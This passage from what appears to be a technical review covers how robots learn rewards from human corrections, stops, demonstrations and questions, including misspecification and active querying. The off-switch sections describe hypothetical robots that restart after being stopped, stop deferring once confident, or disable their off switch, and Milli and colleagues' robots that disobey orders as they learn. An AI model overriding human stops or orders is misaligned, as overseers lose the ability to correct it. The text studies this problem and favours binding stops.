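D* takes too long to find while a person is holding the arm, because the search covers both the timing and force of every push. The researchers find it beforehand for a sample of weights and store the results, so the robot computes only D during the task.

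The researchers compared this method with one that treats corrections as independent and one that waits for the final trajectory. Nine people each corrected a pair of real Franka arms in five runs. The researchers told each person which preferences to convey and showed them a desired trajectory. The robot then had to pick the right reward from three candidates.

| Method | Correct reward identified |
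|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Final trajectory only | 53% |
| Independent corrections | 31% |

Guessing would have scored 33%. The independent method sometimes rated the right reward as likely at first, then as less likely as more corrections arrived. Results varied widely between participants, and the task favoured the sequence method because no single push could express what people wanted. In an online study with 15 participants, the sequence method was again the most accurate, but learning from the final trajectory worked about as well when there was only one simulated robot to steer.

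The method covers the corrections within one run, starting from one planned trajectory. Over a year, a robot could treat each run as a single signal and multiply the likelihoods of all the runs. That would solve the problem in the grocery bag example but not the one in the camera example, because the camera's error carries over from one run to the next.

### Keeping a belief or a best guess

The robot has to store its estimate between signals. If there are ten weights with ten possible levels each, a full belief takes ten billion probabilities, while a single best guess takes only ten numbers. The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley use for corrections stores ten estimates, plus 55 numbers for their variances and how their errors are related.

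The difference matters more as signals accumulate, because the filter's gain shrinks along with its variance. According to *Learning with Confidence* (2025), this gain minimizes the expected squared error if the noise is independent. In the earlier example, the gain for the height weight was 0.80 for the first correction. With the same noise, it would be 0.44 for the second, 0.10 for the tenth and 0.01 for the hundredth. A clumsy push after three months therefore barely moves the filter's estimate, whereas with a fixed learning rate of 0.5, the hundredth push moves the estimate as strongly as the first. Even if each push points to the true weight on average, the variance of the fixed-rate estimate never falls below 0.083, while the filter's falls to 0.0025 after 100 corrections.

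The filter has two weaknesses. Its variance shrinks by the same amount whether a new correction agrees with the estimate or contradicts it, so it becomes just as certain about a person who pushes left and right on alternate days as about one who always pushes left. It also represents its belief as a bell curve, which has only one peak. If the evidence shows that somebody wants the cup either very low or very high, the filter's best estimate may be in the middle, where they don't want it. A full belief can represent both possibilities.

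### Mixed signals without a list of features

All of these estimates assume that the designer has listed the right features. Mehta and Losey (2022) drop that assumption in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They train a neural network to compute a reward from the state of the robot and the objects around it, without using weights on named features.

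Their method turns every signal into comparisons. For a demonstration, it bends the person's trajectory at random into several nearby ones and trains the network to score the original higher. For a correction, the corrected stretch should beat both the robot's original stretch and random variations of the correction. When the person ranks trajectories, the method uses the ranking directly. The training loss adds up

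−log [exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse)))]

over all the comparisons. The robot stores every signal and retrains after each new one. It trains three networks on the same data and averages their scores, and where they disagree it can ask the person to compare two trajectories.

In simulations and a user study, the method learned tasks more accurately than existing methods, especially tasks the robot had no features for. It doesn't include stops, though a designer could add each one as a comparison between the frozen trajectory and the planned one.

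The number of comparisons the designer generates from each kind of signal serves a similar purpose to a separate β for each kind, which the method doesn't have. Mehta and Losey gave all three kinds equal importance. The designer can generate twenty training comparisons from one demonstration, but they aren't twenty independent pieces of evidence about the person. The method also assumes that the person's path is better than random variations of it. If somebody guided a heavy arm low over the laptop because they couldn't lift it, the network learns that slightly higher paths are worse. All three networks learn this, so their agreement doesn't show that it's correct.

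### When people change what they want

Combining a year of signals makes sense only if they all come from the same reward, but during that year a person might move their laptop to another room, start working in a hurry or become more relaxed about the arm. Their standards can also change without any change in what they want.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied how people's standards change, using recordings of 50 people rating software agents that were learning to play three simulated games. Each person rated agents for five or ten minutes per game. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings at different times, particularly in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to succeed. Inattention could also cause some of this variation.

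Their method compares ratings only within windows of ten ratings, which cover about five seconds, and treats differences smaller than 5% of the rating scale as ties. A slow change in someone's standards then largely cancels out, because it affects the ratings of both behaviours in a pair. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the method beat one in all three games that learned directly from the raw ratings. Removing the windows made it perform worse. With ratings from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind the raw-ratings method in one game.

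Ji and Chen got their best results by combining the reward models of all 50 people. That suits a game in which everyone wants the same thing, but a household robot has to learn what a particular person wants.

Short windows don't help if the person's preferences themselves change. The robot then has to discount old signals. A common way is to raise the old belief to a power slightly below 1, called the *forgetting factor*, before multiplying in the new signal:

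new belief ∝ (old belief)^0.95 · P(c | θ)

A signal has full weight when it arrives, 0.95 after one later signal and 0.36 after twenty. However many signals the robot receives, the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so its effective memory is about twenty signals.

Forgetting limits how certain the robot can become. Suppose each signal favours the right candidate over a wrong one by 1.25 to 1. Without forgetting, the odds grow forever. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, they level off at 1.25²⁰, or 87 to 1. The last column of the table shows how many signals the robot then needs to switch candidates if the person's preference reverses.

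| Forgetting factor | Effective memory | Highest odds | Signals needed after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 signals | 9 to 1 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 signals | 87 to 1 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 signals | 4.9 billion to 1 | 69 |

A robot that discounts old evidence may not retain enough information to identify its reward function. Telling ten billion candidates apart takes 33.2 bits, and twenty comparisons provide at most 20. A discount factor of 0.95 gives the robot an effective memory of about twenty comparisons, so if it learns ten weights from comparisons alone, it will probably never determine all of them.

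With a single factor, each new signal also discounts what the robot learned about every other preference. After twenty signals about the vase, the robot has lost most of what it knew about the laptop, even if the person's preference about the laptop hasn't changed. A filter can avoid this by raising the variance of each weight separately, quickly for preferences that tend to change and slowly for those that don't.

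### Fewer signals from a better robot

People correct and stop a robot when it does something wrong, so the better it gets, the fewer signals it receives. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm ten times a week at first, but only once a month after half a year. If the robot keeps its last twenty signals, they cover two weeks at the first rate and twenty months at the second. The robot is therefore slowest to detect a change when it has been working well for a long time.

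The designer could discount by the day instead. With a factor of 0.95 per day, evidence of 87 to 1 falls to 1.2 to 1 after sixty days without a signal. The robot has then nearly forgotten that the person minds coffee above the laptop, because it behaved so well that nobody needed to remind it. It starts to make the old mistakes, and the person has to teach it again.

Counting silence as weak approval would slow this down if someone was watching and could easily interrupt. Having the robot occasionally ask questions would also help, because it could get answers without making a mistake first.

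### Networks that lose earlier lessons

A robot that learns its reward function with a neural network can forget earlier signals even without a forgetting factor. The network uses the same connections for the laptop, the vase and the table edge. If the robot trains only on its latest signals, say about the vase, it adjusts these connections to fit them and may undo what it learned about the laptop. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

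In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained one large network on five single-arm tasks in turn, including stacking bowls, hanging up a cup and folding a towel, with 500 demonstrations of each. They scored each task out of 100, with credit for partial success. After the fifth task, the average score was 31.4, and the robot scored 0 on hanging up the cup.

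The remedy they tested is *replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training. When about one training batch in five came from the store, the average score rose to 97.2. Even with at most ten stored demonstrations shared among all the earlier tasks, the robot lost almost nothing, but with only one per task, its scores on earlier tasks fell by 9 points on average. Using replay in half of the batches protected the old tasks even better but made new ones harder to learn.

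That network copies demonstrations and doesn't learn a reward, so the figures don't show how much a reward model would forget. The mechanism of forgetting is the same, though. Mehta and Losey retrain on every stored signal, which is a complete form of replay.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) learns a reward in a system that trains on one task after another. Its reward model watches videos of experts and estimates how far a task has progressed, and the robot is rewarded for progress. Replay and a penalty for changing important connections protect the robot's policy. After three simulated tasks, the average success rate was 74%, compared with 25% for a robot that simply kept training. Without the two protections, the robot could still learn the last task reasonably well, but its average across the tasks fell sharply.

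Of these two systems, only Pref-GUIDE learns from signals people give while the robot or agent is acting. It uses at most ten minutes of ratings per person and game, then continues training the agent without the person. ProgAgent's reward comes from the videos, which stay available throughout training, so its reward model never has to retain information from a push three months ago. Neither paper tests whether a reward model can adapt as a person's wishes change over months.

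Replay and forgetting work against each other when a person's preferences change. Suppose the person pushed the cup away from the laptop all winter and then bought a waterproof keyboard. A robot that replays the winter's pushes as often as newer signals keeps relearning a preference the person no longer has. The robot could date each signal and replay old ones less often, but it would then also lose lessons that still hold, such as keeping the cup upright.

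## When more signals make the robot confidently wrong

Combining signals helps only if the person's real reward is among the robot's candidates and the robot's model of how people choose is roughly right. An error in either assumption is called a *misspecification*, and it can make the robot become certain of a wrong reward as it receives more data. This differs from partial identifiability, where more of the same data leaves the robot undecided between several rewards, one of which is right.

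### The least bad candidate wins

Suppose a person wants the arm to keep the coffee away from their laptop, but the robot has only one feature, the cup's closeness to the table. The person pushes the cup sideways, off the laptop, and accidentally lowers it, raising its closeness to the table by 0.3. As in the earlier push example, β is 5 and the effort costs 0.1. The robot considers that the person might want the cup low (weight +1), not care about its height (0) or want it high (−1). The probabilities that the person would push this way are 0.73, 0.38 and 0.12, respectively.

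| Pushes so far | Wants the cup low | Doesn't care about height | Wants the cup high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | less than 0.0001 |

As its belief shifts, the robot carries the cup lower, so the coffee passes closer to the keyboard and the person has even more reason to push. (The table assumes that every push lowers the cup by the same amount.)

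Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates on the list and keeps nothing back for "none of these". After n signals, the odds of θ against θ′ have changed by a factor of about

exp(n × average of log[P(c | θ) / P(c | θ′)])

where the average is over what the person actually does. The belief therefore concentrates on the candidate that predicts the person best on average, even if it predicts them badly. If half of the sideways pushes had raised the cup instead of lowering it, the winner would have been "doesn't care about height". That is true of this person, but the robot would still know nothing about the laptop.

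In the example, even the winning candidate assigns ten pushes in a row a probability of only 4%, which is a warning sign. A candidate based only on the laptop, with each push counted as an improvement of 0.4, would have assigned them 13%. The robot's final belief doesn't show this, because its probabilities add up to 1 however poorly all the candidates fit the pushes.

### Noticing that nothing fits

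*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks how well its candidates explain a signal before learning from it. The robot estimates β together with θ instead of fixing β. If a signal makes sense under some candidate, β is high for that candidate. If the person seems to act at random under every candidate, β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask or ignore the signal. The method keeps every weight vector at length 1 so that the values of β are comparable.

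The test used demonstrations from twelve people, who guided a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It allowed for 19 possible sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
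|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the robot's hand away from their body | No | Low β for every candidate |
| The same, from another starting position | No | In some cases, "avoid the laptop" with high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all twelve |

In the third row, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot could explain them well, but wrongly, as attempts to avoid the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took a shorter path. With all twelve demonstrations, the robot's confidence was low again, though it still slightly favored the laptop explanation. The check can therefore fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one, and varied signals help expose the failure.

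The last row shows the opposite problem. The mathematically best path lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, while most people lowered it gradually. The robot had the right feature but couldn't easily recognise ordinary human behaviour as an attempt to optimise that feature.

The full calculation is too slow while somebody is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut for corrections. The robot finds the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the push it received:

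β̂ = k / (2λ·(‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on effort. With two directions and λ = 1, suppose a person who wants the cup away from the laptop pushes 4 units sideways and 3 down. If the robot knows only about height, it calculates that pushing 3 units straight down would have changed the height by the same amount, so β̂ = 2/(2·(25 − 9)), or 0.06. A person who wants the cup lower might push 3 units down and accidentally 0.5 sideways, which gives a β̂ of 4. The robot then scales its usual weight update by roughly the probability that a known feature explains the push. It learns to estimate that probability beforehand from pushes whose purpose the researchers know.

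To collect such pushes, they asked another twelve people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. They calculated what β̂ would have been for robots that modeled different subsets of these features. It was significantly higher when the robot modeled the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the model still noticeably changed the modeled features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

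Twelve more people then corrected an arm that either learned from every push or estimated β first. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and tilted the cup in the other two. In one task of each pair, the arm lacked the feature that participants had to correct.

| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | No significant difference | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
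| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not feel that the arm understood them or did the task any better. This is expected because a robot that ignores a push meant to straighten a tilted cup avoids wrongly changing its other weights but still carries the cup tilted.

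A low β also has more than one possible cause. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and a clumsy push can look much like a push about something the robot doesn't know about. Adding many candidates to the list makes detection harder, because with enough of them, one nearly always fits any single signal. The robot then needs many varied signals before it can notice that no candidate fits them all.

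### Teaching the missing feature

When the robot infers that a feature may be missing, it can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β̂ prompts the robot to request *feature traces*. A trace is a short movement from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "above the laptop", the person puts the robot's hand over the middle of the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.

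The robot trains a small neural network φ to give each position a feature value between 0 and 1. It treats any two positions on a trace as a comparison, in which the earlier one should have the higher value:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

It also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. In the experiments, an average trace had 39 positions, which is 741 pairs, so ten such traces would give 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 between their starts and ends. These comparisons depend on one another, but each trace gives information about every position along it. A demonstration shows only that the whole path was good, leaving the robot to work out what matters and how much.

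After training, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and reprocesses the push that its earlier features couldn't explain. The new feature explains that push, so the push now raises or lowers the feature's weight in the usual way.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and had to learn a third. They compared it with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The network had the same two features and more data per example. At every number of traces or demonstrations tested, up to ten, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward. It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

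An expert gave those traces. Twelve other people then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out work on the real arm. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on their features, with weights set by an expert's pushes, were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations. But all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. It is less clear whether somebody who has just shoved an arm away in irritation could name and demonstrate what was missing, especially if it is something like comfort.

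The method also depends on what the robot measures. The researchers had to train each feature on positions alone or orientations alone, because the network picked up accidental patterns when given both. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Networks that had this input and represented the scene as a graph of objects came close to zero error for the closed cup. Even if the person can supply the features, the designer still has to anticipate which raw measurements the robot will need.

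A designer can also collect traces before any problem arises. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them.

### Options the person never had

A robot with the right features can still learn the wrong reward function if it misjudges which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

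The same thing can happen with the heavy arm that a person couldn't lift over the laptop. Suppose there are three routes, and the robot considers whether the person is careful or relaxed.

| Route | Reward for a careful person | Reward for a relaxed person |
|---|---|---|
| High, clear of the laptop | 0 | −1 |
| Low, over the corner | −1 | −0.5 |
| Low, over the middle | −2 | 0 |

The person is careful but can't manage the high route, so they show the route over the corner. If the robot knows this and β is 2, it expects a careful person to show that route 88% of the time and a relaxed person 27% of the time. If it assumes that all three routes were possible, it expects 12% and 24%, because a careful person should have gone high. After five such demonstrations, the robot puts the odds that the person is careful at about 380 to 1 if it has the correct choice set, but with the wrong one it puts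 the odds that they are relaxed at about 40 to 1.

When a person does something that is not on the robot's list of options, the error in the list is easy to detect. Freedman and colleagues studied errors that stay hidden, using simulated demonstrations in four small gridworlds with lava and a goal. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. In most cases it lost none, because the error changed its belief too little to affect its behaviour. The robot tended to become overconfident when it overlooked some options but not the best one, and underconfident when it added options worse than the best one available to the person.

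They also proved that some of these errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would pick the same option from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Whatever it loses in one case it gains in the other, so the expected loss is zero. (A robot can do better with a wrong choice set if the error happens to push its belief towards the truth.)

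The largest losses occurred when the person's real set of options and the set the robot assumed each had options the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's set. The worst of these losses were about ten times as large as the worst from the other errors the paper compares them with. In the extreme case, the choice the robot attributes to the person is the worst possible one for their true reward, so the robot infers the opposite of that reward.

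A small, plausible error about which options a person considered can be enough to mislead the robot. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because that is what people take "goal" to mean. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The best path the person considered was long and touched lava, and the robot took their choice of it as a sign of what they liked. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, not corrections or stops.

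### The wrong model of mistakes

The robot can also misjudge how people choose. If it is wrong only about β, which sets how noisy their choices are, the damage depends on how the robot uses its estimate of θ. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that plans with the single best-fitting θ takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only stretches or shrinks that θ. The proof assumes that people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern. If the robot instead averages over its whole belief, a wrong β can change its actions, because β also determines how quickly signals outweigh its starting belief.

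A systematic bias is more serious. Suppose the detour requires extra effort immediately, while passing over the laptop brings a penalty of 5 one step later. Anna rates the effort at 1 and Ben rates it at 3. If both plan ahead, both take the detour, and the robot can't tell them apart. If both are short-sighted and count the later penalty at 40% of its value, they treat it as 2, so Anna still takes the detour but Ben passes over the laptop.

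A robot that knows Anna and Ben are short-sighted can now tell that Anna rates the effort below 2 and Ben rates it above 2. A robot that assumes they plan ahead concludes that Ben rates it above 5, and every further run seems to confirm this. So the same bias can make behaviour more informative or more misleading, depending on whether the robot's model accounts for it.

*Human irrationality* reports this benefit in all three environments it tested, for some kinds and amounts of irrationality. It also proves that some biases can make behaviour more informative than rational behaviour by an arbitrarily large factor. Its conclusion is encouraging, because learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. But the robot needs to know something about how a person plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn this from behaviour alone.

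### The value of asking first

False confidence can also keep the robot from leaving a decision to the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

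In the cup task, suppose carrying the coffee over the laptop is worth 4 if the person doesn't mind and −6 if they do, and being off is worth 0. A reliable person lets the robot go ahead only if they don't mind. The last column is for a person who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the person doesn't mind | Act at once | Ask a reliable person | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
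|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

When an action has a 70% chance of being good, asking a reliable person first is worth 1.80 more than acting without asking, because they would prevent all the bad outcomes. At 99%, the difference is 0.06 because bad outcomes are rare. With the less reliable person, acting without asking is better above 93%, because they would veto a good action more often than a bad one.

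Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the value of the action is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

value of asking = σ²·E[slope] − |μ|·P(override)

The slope is how sharply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. As the belief narrows, σ² approaches zero and only the second term remains, so a completely certain robot will defer only to a perfectly rational person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to beliefs and human errors of any shape, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

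A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A designer also can't solve the problem by keeping the robot unsure forever. In their simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but were less useful, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. The robot has to be as uncertain as the evidence justifies, and misspecification prevents that.

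### Stops that look like slips

Suppose the robot above is 99% sure that the person doesn't mind, and the person, who errs 10% of the time, presses the button. Someone who minds is nine times as likely to press it as someone who doesn't, so the odds that the person doesn't mind fall from 99:1 to 11:1. Carrying on still appears to be worth 3.2, so a robot that could restart itself would. After a second stop, the odds are 1.2:1 and carrying on appears to be worth −0.5, so the robot would stay off.

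Two stops are enough here because "the person minds" was one of the robot's candidate explanations. A robot without a laptop feature lacks that candidate, so it attributes every stop to a mistake or to some other feature. Suppose its only feature is closeness to the table, and it compares a low path (closeness 1), a frozen arm at medium height (0.5) and a high path (0). A positive weight on closeness makes the low path best, and a negative weight makes the high path best. No weight makes the frozen arm the single best option, so however often the person presses stop, the robot never finds a reward under which stopping was clearly right.

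Milli and colleagues studied this with simulated people who gave a robot an order in each round. The robot estimated the reward from all the orders so far and then did what it thought best, even if the person had just ordered something else. With the right features, it earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed, because it could correct the person's mistakes. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders. With missing features, it obeyed less often than it should have and could earn less than the obedient robot. With irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often and still earned more than the obedient robot.

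The main objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty to keep it correctable is that the robot defers because it expects to learn from the person, and it stops deferring when it thinks it has learned enough, even if its model is wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an entry on the website Arbital that calls a closely related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. They also point out that their result assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. A household robot that also learns from pushes and demonstrations has such sources.

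One of several responses Milli and colleagues offer is to give the robot too many features instead of too few. The robot then needs more signals to learn the extra weights, and, as Bobu and colleagues warn, a richer list of features makes it harder to notice that something is still missing.

Another proposal is for the robot to obey for an initial period and use that time to test its model. If it estimates the reward parameters θ from a single order, the best-fitting θ should nearly always make that order the best choice. When this fails too often, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot that ran this test did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

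The simulations, though, drew each feature independently at random. In a kitchen, features tend to change together, as they did when people protecting their clothes also avoided the laptop. A robot could explain such orders well using the wrong feature, and so pass its own test and stop obeying.

A designer can make stops binding regardless of the robot's judgement. Many robot arms already have an emergency stop that cuts the power directly. Milli and colleagues show that obedience leads to worse results when people make mistakes, but they recommend that robots lean towards obeying while their models are unreliable. In the cup task, a mistaken stop only delays the coffee, while ignoring a stop may ruin a laptop. A binding stop doesn't correct the reward, however, so the arm will plan the same path again when somebody switches it back on.

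## Ways to need fewer signals

A robot that asks questions can pick ones whose answers it doesn't know, whereas a person chooses when to push or stop it, and that signal often confirms something the robot could have guessed.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the robot has learned that the person will accept a detour to keep coffee away from the laptop, but not how long a detour. It considers 16 equally likely limits: 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 80 centimetres of extra path. It can show the person the straight route and a detour of any length and ask which they prefer. The expected information gain of a question is

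gain = H(θ) − Σ P(answer)·H(θ | answer)

This is the same average fall in uncertainty as before, calculated from the robot's belief instead of from the predictability of the answer.

| Detour shown | Candidates that accept it | Candidates that refuse it | Gain in bits, reliable person | Gain in bits, person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cm | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 8 cm | 15 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

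The person will probably accept the 8-centimetre detour, and the robot then rules out only one candidate. If the person answers reliably, a robot that always splits the candidates evenly finds the right limit in four questions, while one that starts with the shortest detour and works upwards may need 15.

A question with equally likely answers is not enough if the person can't tell the options apart. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that has learned only that its owner wants to merge at 20 to 30 miles per hour. If it asked whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1, both answers would be equally likely, but the owner would be guessing. An older rule for choosing questions, *volume removal*, favors those with equally likely answers. The researchers prove that no question scores higher under this rule than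 asking the person to compare two copies of the same trajectory, while information gain gives that question a score of zero.

Fifteen people tested the two rules for choosing questions in two simulated tasks, and 12 people tested them while watching a real Fetch arm. For each task, each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Bıyık later reported a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over the methods of the time.

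The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for instance to account for the person's time, and the robot stops when even the best question would gain less than its penalty.

Information gain works best when the reward has only a few weights. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), it is the state of the art for such rewards, but the underlying Bayesian methods take a lot of computation to scale up to neural networks. Designers who use networks usually train several and ask about the pair of trajectories on which the networks disagree most, as Mehta and Losey's robot can do.

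An informative question may also show the user two bad trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which such questions were easy to answer but could mislead people into thinking the robot had learned less than it had. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) therefore addresses how users perceive the robot's progress, and combines a belief over reward weights with a direct search for behaviour that the user will rank highly.

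### Asking about a different scene

Sometimes no pair of trajectories in the current scene would help the robot tell candidate weights apart. The weights (−5, −2) and (−5, −3), for example, both favoured the detour until somebody put a vase beside the laptop. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the robot search in simulation for a scene that reveals such a difference.

The robot draws several very different sets of weights from its belief and plans the best trajectory for each. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest. An outer search repeats this in other scenes, for example with the objects on the table in new positions, and picks the scene with the most informative pair. Tung and colleagues report that this method learns more accurate rewards from fewer questions than existing methods do, in simulation and in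 a user study.

Villin and colleagues' robot similarly needed fewer demonstrations by picking its own mazes. However, a person judging an imagined scene is judging an animation, and may feel differently about a real cup above a real keyboard.

### Demonstrations first

A robot that can ask for different kinds of signal can apply the formula to each kind and request the one with the largest gain. Jeon and colleagues propose this approach and tested a version of it in simulations, where demonstrations were better early on and comparisons were better later. The simulations used 50 different true rewards on grids of coloured squares, where the reward depended on how red, green and blue each square was. On four new grids, a robot that could ask for both kinds of signal had lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and it reached that level in fewer rounds than one limited to comparisons.

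Their selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations because it judged a demonstration by how many candidates it would leave on average, but a comparison by how many it would leave after the less helpful answer. The simulated person never made a mistake. The robot also ignored the extra effort of giving a demonstration, although the researchers note that a designer could subtract a penalty for it.

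Bıyık and colleagues give a general argument for the same order. If D is the demonstration, the total information is

I(θ; D) + I(θ; answers | D)

The first term is the same whenever the person gives the demonstration. The second can be larger if the demonstration comes first, because the robot can then choose its questions in the light of it. Once the person has led the cup round the laptop, the robot doesn't need to ask whether they mind coffee above the keyboard and can ask how long a detour they would accept. (The robot plans only one question ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that no guarantee shows how close this comes to the best series of questions.)

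In simulation, the order made a small but consistent difference. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more, as the table shows.

| Simulated task | Comparisons needed after one demonstration | Comparisons needed without one, for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

On the Fetch task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are hard to give on that task, and that several poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights. They recommend starting with a single demonstration as the most reliable choice.

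In a test on the real arm, fifteen people taught it to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They found that the robot trained with both did the task better, and they preferred training it. When the obstacle was closer than in training, some of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal, because they had learned too large a penalty for going near the obstacle. However, participants did not find the combined method easier. The robot still used volume removal to choose its questions, and it took about 45 seconds to generate each one.

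### Questions about what the person neglected

Demonstrations help the robot choose its questions only if it knows which parts of them to trust. A person who is concentrating on keeping a cup away from a laptop may carry it close to their own body without intending to. If the robot takes that closeness for a preference, it starts with a false belief and has to use some of its questions to correct it.

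In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) revise the robot's belief about the reward function before it asks its first question. A method from their earlier work uses variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person neglected, and a language model estimates which features are irrelevant to the task. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight before the first question |
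|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop (well demonstrated) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person (neglected) | −0.1 ± 0.1 | Could be anything |
| Distance from an apple (irrelevant) | 0.3 ± 0.1 | Close to 0 |

The robot is now very uncertain only about the second weight, so questions about the distance from the person have the highest information gain. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

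In simulations with two scenes, the edited belief gave rewards that averaged 13.0% better than the unedited belief's after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions.

The robot sometimes classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected and discarded what it had learned about it. Its reward was then worse at first, until the person's answers made up for the loss. When only one feature had been neglected, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the reward got worse again. This happened because the simulated person was judging that feature alone, so the robot never learned how to weigh it against the others.

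Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two versions of the coffee task. The edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers told participants what the robot should do. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when that list is wrong.

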